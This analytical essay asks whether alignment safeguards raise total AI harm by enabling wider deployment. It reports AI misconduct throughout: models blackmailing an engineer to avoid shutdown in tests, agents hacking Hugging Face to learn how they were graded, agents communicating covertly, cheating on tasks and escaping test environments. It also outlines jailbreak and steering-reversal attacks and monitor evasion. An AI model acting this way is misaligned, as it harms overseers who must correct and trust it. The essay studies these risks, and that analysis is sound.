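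Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with some safeguards removed. At first only a small group of organisations could use it, mainly to defend computer systems and infrastructure. Anthropic released the next versions in the same way in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that safeguards for cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Fable 5.2 also costs 20 per cent less than Fable 5 did, which gives people another reason to use it more.

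One model exists in two versions, and only the version with more safeguards is available to everyone. This is about as close to a direct comparison as the public record allows, but it mainly concerns filters against misuse, not the training that gives a model its aims and habits. Safeguards alone also don't determine whether a model is available. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that government directives had earlier forced Fable and Mythos models off the market.

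OpenAI's decisions that autumn depended more directly on alignment. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported in September that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

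OpenAI apparently improved the model's alignment and could then release it. If so, poor alignment delayed the company's next release by only about a month. GPT-6.2 may have differed from GPT-6.1 in other ways, so the order of events does not prove that better alignment made the release possible.

Anthropic also began to hold models back. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes a 30 November essay in which Amodei wrote that the company had "paused the general release of new frontier models". Anthropic had found that its filters for detecting misuse were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring.

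In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had separately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and make the model harder to steal.

Companies like to present their releases as the reward for good safety work, so their announcements are weak evidence of why they release models. A pause is better evidence because it usually costs money. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after it announced the pause, so investors did not seem to expect much of a loss. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have had a gap anyway.

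Together, these decisions make it likely that safeguards affect when the most capable models are released and who can use them. Anthropic has more or less said that better filters will let it release its next models to the public sooner.

### Whether release would have come anyway

The premise about deployment also requires that companies deploy AI more than they would have without alignment techniques. A company without good safeguards might withhold its model, but it might also release it as it is.

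Competition makes the second outcome more likely. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one company holds back a model, a rival will probably release something similar soon, unless the rivals hold back too.

Some rivals have much weaker safeguards. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without the company's filters, and BadLlama showed how cheaply people can undo safety training. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, researchers at Cisco, a maker of network equipment, tested it with 50 harmful requests and an automated method for getting round refusals. R1 complied with all 50, while OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26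 per cent. R1's weak safeguards did not stop DeepSeek from releasing it, and within days the company's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in the United States.

R1 was much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so its release doesn't prove that a company would be as willing to release a model with Fable's skill at hacking. But it shows that alignment is not a general condition for release.

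Forecasts suggest that one company's alignment problems have little effect on the pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model implies Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic had been satisfied with its alignment work in November and started on time, dangerous capabilities would have arrived only a few days sooner.

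This forecast does not cover the pause in releases, which affects how many people use a model more than how soon someone builds a better one. Restrictions on a company's own use of its models could matter more than the delay in training. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

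Alignment may also increase deployment by giving safety-minded people a reason to build advanced AI. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer, because rivals copy its good practices to compete for staff and customers. He says this "Race to the Top" works best for a leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even its own practices are far from good enough.

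Amodei claims that the total risk is smaller than it would have been without Anthropic. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. Its recent staff transfers count in its favour. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. In Gan's model, labs respond to better safety research by speeding up, whereas these transfers should slow Anthropic down.

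The effect on total harm depends on how much later a similar model would otherwise have been released. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can release a model with safeguards today, and that without them it or a rival would release a similar model in six months. People would use either model at the same rate until something better replaced it two years from now. The safeguards lengthen the period of use from 18 months to 24, an increase of a third. By the break-even rule, total harm rises only if the safeguards cut harm per use by less than 25 per cent.

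If nobody would have released a similar model without safeguards, any harm the model does is extra. This could be true for a few dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, for as long as every leading company holds back. For ordinary chatbots, a shorter delay before someone released a similar model is much more realistic. Holding back a model with good safeguards could even increase harm if its users turned to a rival's model with worse safeguards.

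### Making safety a legal condition for release

Amodei wants the law to make the release of AI models depend on their safety. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his proposal to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security improve to match. CyberScoop reports that he is also open to limits on computing power for AI research, but prefers his own proposal because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

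In Trammell's formula, the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where C is the developer's level of capability or deployment and S is the amount of safety work. If such a law required a 99 per cent chance of survival, the developer could raise C to about 0.01 × S. Doubling S would double the permitted C and leave survival at 99 per cent, which is a full offset on Evans's scale. Further safety work would let people have more capable AI but would not make them any safer.

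That would still be much better than the outcome in Trammell's model without a law, where the developer accepts a 47 per cent chance of survival when S is 4. The law would also prevent backfire, because the risk could never rise above the legal limit.

Requiring alignment before release works only if regulators can measure the risk. If a company finds a way to make its models do better in tests without making them safer, the law will let more dangerous models through. Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block a release but expects disputes over these decisions because no one can yet assess the risks well. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would not loosen just because a model had done well in a safety test.

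## Whether wider AI deployment enlarges the harms alignment targets

Good safeguards probably help companies release their most capable models to more people, so the safeguards' effect on total harm depends on how much they cut harm per use. This effect could differ between the harms that alignment targets. In an accident, a model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. In misuse, a model helps someone do harm on purpose. In a loss of control, AI systems act against their developers in ways that people cannot stop.

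To settle this question, researchers would need to know the rate of each harm and the amount of use. Companies publish far more about what their models can do than about either. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that leading developers consistently report results for capability tests but not for most safety tests.

### How fast harm per use has to fall

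*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites a survey of six countries in which the share of people using generative AI weekly rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025. If use per user stayed the same, total use grew 1.9-fold. By the break-even rule, harm per use then had to fall by 47 per cent in that year to keep total harm constant.

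The number of users cannot grow like this for long, because it would rise only another 2.9-fold even if everyone in those countries took up AI. But the amount each person uses has no such limit, especially now that one person can run hundreds of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision.

An agent's mistakes can also do more damage than a chatbot's, because an agent can delete files or spend money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better training cuts the failure rate by 90 per cent. If each failure did the same harm as before, use could grow tenfold before total harm returned to its original level. But if use triples and each failure does five times as much harm, total harm rises by half.

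### Accidents

The best series of failure rates comes from a test Anthropic published in 2025. The test puts a model in a fictional situation where it can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

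If real accidents had fallen as steeply, hardly any growth in use could cancel the gain. But a score of zero over 1,000 trials is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent. The test also covers only a few kinds of misbehaviour in contrived stories.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed the earlier failures to Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. That was enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models began to use tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved considerably more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the training applied only to the Claude character. So harm per use can rise when use moves to a new setting, even if the model behaves as well as before in the old one.

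Real incidents are harder to count. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examined how agents behaved inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to a third-party summary, METR analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour and found that agents had cheated in 16 per cent of their successes on hard tasks. If that rate held, doubling the number of such successes would double the number of cheats.

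The figure of 44 counts only the incidents the companies noticed. If they noticed 80 per cent of all such incidents, there were 55 in total, and if they noticed 10 per cent, there were 440. Better monitoring raises the count even when behaviour has not changed. Companies could also leave the exercise quietly, which may have kept bad results out of it.

Someone also has to decide what counts as misalignment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained about a letter Anthropic wrote to Congress after incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic described the incidents in the letter as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". By that description they would not count as misalignment, though the company later backed away from it.

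The best-known AI accident of 2026 happened during a test, when hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them (Kapoor and Narayanan, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, 2026). Other OpenAI agents broke the rules by using an old wiki to communicate with one another, or tried to upload malicious software to a public code repository. In September, METR's president discussed the Hugging Face break-in and similar problems across the industry before a Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

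Serious accidents have almost certainly become more common since 2024, when few agents could have hacked anything, but this does not show that alignment caused the increase. OpenAI would have had to test its agents however well they behaved, and better-behaved agents would have stayed out of Hugging Face's systems. The incidents show that the number of public users is a poor measure of exposure, because some of the riskiest use takes place inside AI companies before release.

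### Misuse

No company seems to publish a rate of harmful compliance that can be compared across generations of its models. In Cisco's test of early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 complied with every harmful request and OpenAI's o1-preview with 26 per cent. The test compared the two companies' models at one point in time, so it does not show how either company's rate has changed.

Training against misuse clearly has some effect. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful. When a tester posed as an opponent of AI who wanted to slow its progress, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named some. OpenAI then trained it to refuse such requests. But the company never meant to release the early version, so comparing the two versions overstates how much misuse the training prevented.

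Filters can also fail without anyone noticing. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters, which affected protection against help with known chemical and biological weapons. A company that believes its filter stops 95 per cent of dangerous requests will expect total harm to fall unless such requests grow twentyfold, but if the filter really stops 50 per cent, twofold growth would cancel the benefit.

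Amodei, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, says that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. This is evidence that the safeguards have some effect. We can infer little from it about the total harm, because nobody knows how many attempts got through, or how many of the people who were blocked would have tried without a capable model to ask.

### Loss of control

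A catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so it has no observed rate, and companies rate the risk in words instead. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, according to a security blogger, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

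The rating therefore rose during a period when new Claude models scored perfectly on the blackmail test. The risk also depends on what models can do and where they are used, so a rate can improve on a test while the total risk gets worse.

METR reviewed both assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the low rating partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited abilities. A year later, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again agreed that the risk was low and attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

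Those limits are receding. AP (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

A low rating could reassure people for the wrong reason. If they credit alignment for a safety record that existed because models were too weak to do much harm, they may trust the next, stronger model too much. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

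So far the companies do not look complacent. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that after the summer's incidents both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Visible failures seem to have made them more careful, so false reassurance may be a greater danger after a long period without such failures.

### Training that improves the test score

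Light cigarettes did well on the smoking machine because manufacturers designed them around it. A model can similarly do well on a safety test because developers trained it on cases that resemble the test, an effect that Kutasov and colleagues produced deliberately.

Researchers generated thousands of situations like those in Anthropic's tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant resisting the temptation to misbehave. In the better versions of the data, the assistant also explained its ethical reasons.

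| Added training | Misaligned behaviour in the tests | Growth in use that would cancel the cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | – |
| Good behaviour in similar cases | 15% | 1.5 times |
| The same, with ethical reasons | 3% | 7 times |
| Nearly three times as much of the data with reasons | about 1% | 22 times |

The last column assumes that the tests measure how the model behaves everywhere, but they apparently did not, because this kind of training failed to reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. If the audits are accurate, harm per use hardly changed, and almost any growth in use would raise total harm. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

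Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on cases like those in the test. In situations unlike that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. A buyer who looked only at the blackmail scores would have thought the two models equally safe.

Other training did carry over beyond the test. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on about 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations lowered the test score as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better on a separate audit. This supports the premise that alignment techniques can reduce harm per use, not just the test score.

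The measurement problem closely resembles the one with cigarettes, but Anthropic has acted differently from the tobacco companies. They kept quiet about what smokers actually inhaled, whereas Anthropic published the flaw and has used test-like cases to train only two of its released models. Still, Cotra writes that it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company's training has just taught its models to game the published alignment tests.

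### Trusting the model instead of containing it

Mine owners could rely on the safety lamp and put off sinking another ventilation shaft. *The AI Safety Paradox*, an essay from the Collective Intelligence Project, argues that software developers similarly feel free to leave out other security measures when a company shows that its chatbot refuses to write malicious code. It compares this to a bank that trains honest tellers and then removes its fraud alarms. The essay offers no data on how often developers leave out such measures.

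The Hugging Face break-in fits the argument in part. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known methods of control, which limit what an agent can access regardless of its goals, would have prevented it. They think extra money would now do more good if spent on control than on alignment. But they give no evidence that OpenAI skipped these precautions because it trusted its agents' alignment, and it may have just been in a hurry.

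The lamp and the levee also drew people into places that had been too dangerous, and this comparison fits AI better. A company that trusts its agents can give them sensitive work, such as building the next model. According to Calvin's list, Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks, presumably at Anthropic. In his reply, Amodei treats this as ordinary business. A subtle fault in AI development work could also affect later models, so an average failure rate across all uses would understate the fault's importance.

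Unlike people behind a levee, agents can lose their access within minutes if the company notices a problem, but noticing it is the hard part. In METR's exercise, monitors caught more than 80 per cent of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios. If they caught exactly 80 per cent, a fivefold increase in attempts would leave as many undetected as there would have been with no monitoring and no increase.

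Lower costs increased the use of steam engines, but that pattern applies less directly to AI because a well-aligned model may also do much less harm per task. The cotton gin is a closer parallel, since faster agents make human checking the slow step. A company can then hire more people to check, let agents check one another, or check less. Only checking less clearly raises harm per use.

### Refusals and less guarded models

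If one model refuses a request, the user can turn to an open model, whose weights are published, much as some OxyContin users turned to heroin. Guest and colleagues point out that customers can sometimes also undo a closed model's safety training through the retraining services that companies sell, although a company can monitor for this.

Nobody seems to have published a count of users who moved to a less guarded model after a refusal. Even if many do, refusals are less likely to backfire than in the case of heroin. Heroin was deadlier than the pills it replaced, but open models are usually somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, so users who switch will typically get worse help. If half of the refused users find help that is half as dangerous, the refusals still prevent three quarters of the harm.

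The result could reverse if open models catch up with those that companies host. A company can notice a series of dangerous requests, close the account and warn the police, but nobody monitors a model that runs on the user's own computer. Users who switch to such a model for one forbidden request may keep using it and ask for things they would not have asked a monitored service.

### Removing small failures

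Firefighters stop most mild fires, which leaves the severe ones and lets fuel build up. Alignment training could have both effects on AI failures. It may remove the clumsy misbehaviour that people notice first, which would make the average remaining failure more serious. As with the simulated fires, that alone would not increase the total harm.

The larger worry is that a long run without visible failures may encourage companies to give agents more access and lawmakers to put off rules. A later failure would then do more damage than the small failures that were avoided would have done. This is only a conjecture about AI. The incidents of 2026 suggest that small failures are not yet rare and that people react to them.

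### Alignment that serves a bad user or owner

Everything so far assumes that the developer wants to prevent harm. Guest and colleagues call the opposite case the bad principal problem, where a principal is the person or organisation whose intentions the system follows. Alignment helps a government that wants to watch its citizens, because an aligned system follows the government's orders better and is less likely to cause an accident that hurts the government.

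Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI accidents do 100 units of harm a year and deliberate misuse by the systems' owners does 20. If alignment cuts accidents to 30 but makes misuse four times as effective, total harm falls from 120 to 110. If it makes misuse six times as effective, total harm rises to 150. The outcome depends heavily on who owns the systems, which alignment research cannot determine.

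Ball and Hackemann argue that censorship already works this way. China's internet regulator reportedly has developers test their chatbots with 20,000 to 70,000 questions and prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the models must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. The developers can use the same kind of training that teaches other models to refuse questions about bombs.

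Owners can change a chatbot's answers without a government's orders. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and its tone then changed. Changes to Grok's hidden instructions, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", also led it to praise Hitler.

Censorship is mostly a side effect of alignment, since alignment researchers did not set out to reduce it. It is also unclear whether there would be less censorship without alignment. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that governments can censor AI by banning models, as China has done with Western ones. If chatbots could not be made to refuse political questions, the Chinese government might have allowed none. Alignment may then have given Chinese citizens a useful but censored product that they would not otherwise have had. Ball and Hackemann recommend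 outside scrutiny and competition between models, and do not want alignment research to stop.

West and Aydin's *The AI Alignment Paradox* describes a problem closer to a true backfire. Alignment teaches a model to distinguish good answers from bad ones, and an attacker may be able to reverse that distinction. While a language model works, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers have found that a slanted answer often differs from a neutral one by a roughly constant amount:

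state before a slanted answer ≈ state before a neutral answer + C

Someone with access to the model's internals can add C to get the slant or subtract it to get the opposite slant. West and Aydin argue that the better aligned the model is, the more cleanly C separates good from bad.

An attacker without such access can use the model's good answers instead. West and Aydin asked ChatGPT to rewrite a sentence so that it justified Russia's attack on Ukraine, and it refused, but it agreed to rewrite a sentence that justified the attack so that it no longer did. An attacker could collect thousands of such pairs and train a second model to make the reverse change.

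These attacks seem feasible, but they do not show that alignment increases misuse. A model with no safety training will often give the harmful answer without any attack. Alignment increases total harm through this paradox only if the reversed model is more harmful than an unaligned one, or if attackers have access to a capable model because of alignment. West and Aydin cite some evidence that alignment can make a model easier to manipulate through prompts, but give no figures on actual harm.

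### Why AI may not follow the pattern

An aligned model can reduce harm by taking users from a worse one. In the Cisco test, harmful requests succeeded 26 per cent of the time on o1-preview, 74 percentage points less often than on R1. If these rates held in ordinary use, total harm would fall unless o1-preview attracted more than about 2.8 new harmful requests for each one it took from R1. Real rates are lower because the test used an automated attack, but the calculation shows why growth in the use of a guarded model is not bad in itself.

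Aligned models can also help with alignment. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite the answers in their ethical-advice data to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The trained model misbehaved in 19 per cent of tests without that step and in about 1 per cent with it. People could have done the rewriting, but more slowly and at greater cost. The same abilities also speed up capabilities research, so this advantage matters only if safety research gains at least as much.

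Alignment might improve faster than use grows. A 47 per cent fall in harm per use would have offset the growth in weekly users between 2024 and 2025, and the blackmail rate fell from 96 per cent to nothing detectable in less than a year. Even if most of that drop reflected narrow training, the better methods that followed could offset growth of this size. Offsetting growth in the use of agents would be harder, because their use could grow tenfold or more.

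Developers can also correct their products in a way that lamp makers and cigarette companies could not. British miners were still using unshielded Davy lamps half a century after Davy warned against them, but a company that runs its AI model on its own computers can replace it for every user on the same day.

Kapoor and Narayanan find it reassuring that AI agents' misbehavior in 2026 became known worldwide while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. If this continues, companies will have many chances to fix problems before they become catastrophic. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

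Wider use also brings benefits. Finding information is the most common use in the survey that Ball and Hackemann cite, and most of it presumably does people some good. If twice as many people used AI and harm from accidents and ordinary misuse rose by a tenth, many would think the benefits justified the added harm.

### Harm that allows no correction

People can use a failure to make a technology safer only if they can recover from it. Parliament required mines to have a second way out after the Hartley disaster, and airlines became safer by investigating crashes. If AI systems took control and people could not take it back, nobody could use the experience to make the next system safer.

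Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers reversible and irreversible threats separately, and argues that the company would probably prevent a catastrophe from either in the cases it knows how to look for. The report is less confident about a hidden flaw that affects everything a model does. The limitations it lists include that models may realise they are being tested more often than the company believes, and that their abilities could change suddenly. Either would make it less likely that problems are noticed while they are small.

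The important measure of permanent harm is the chance that it ever happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each release four powerful models a year, and that each model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. Over ten years the chance of catastrophe is 18 per cent. Alignment work that halves the risk per model lowers this to about 10 per cent. If the companies respond by releasing twice as many models, the chance returns to 18 per cent.

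Companies combine several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the safeguards failing for different reasons. Ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but a tenth of the time if they always failed under the same conditions. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques' weaknesses overlap. Their analysis is theoretical, but it gives good reason not to estimate the combined failure rate by multiplying the individual rates.

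### Audits, licences and published totals

Most proposed remedies try to make the risk easier to see or the decision to deploy easier to reverse. Guest and colleagues want outside auditors to assess high-risk systems, because a developer has a stake in finding its own model safe. The value of an outside assessment depends heavily on its terms. In its October review for Anthropic, for example, METR relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

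METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could state its main conclusions freely, but to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), six METR staff have had nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk team since 15 October, and Anthropic cannot veto their published analysis.

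Cotra warns that auditors may have little to check, because companies do not make standard, falsifiable claims about risk and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. Without these, an audit can confirm only that a company followed its own procedure.

It would help with accidents and misuse if AI companies published totals as well as rates. A useful report would give the number of agent tasks, the share in which agents could reach the internet or sensitive systems, the number of incidents by severity, and an estimate of how many incidents the monitors miss. Readers could then see whether the failure rate had fallen enough to offset the growth in use. Companies would probably resist, because those that look carefully for incidents would report more of them than those that don't.

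Guest and colleagues also recommend keeping deployments reversible. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can restrict or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous, but no company can recall weights that people have downloaded. Being able to withdraw a model does not help if the harm is done before anyone notices. Keeping models on company servers also concentrates power in the companies that run them, which makes a bad principal more dangerous.

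Kapoor and Narayanan want lawmakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also propose more research on control, better tools for applying it, and standards for how companies organise their safety work. Liability gives a company a reason to care about the total number of accidents, because twice as many cost it twice as much.

Licensing would go further, but the United States has no such system for AI. Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill by Anthropic that would have replaced many state laws with federal rules. Calvin objected that the bill set an enormously high bar for the government to block a system. He also complained that Anthropic had dropped earlier promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended that change as necessary for flexibility.

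The United States instead has the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies can choose their auditors before they know the standards.

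Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which would put such tests outside the Commission's powers.
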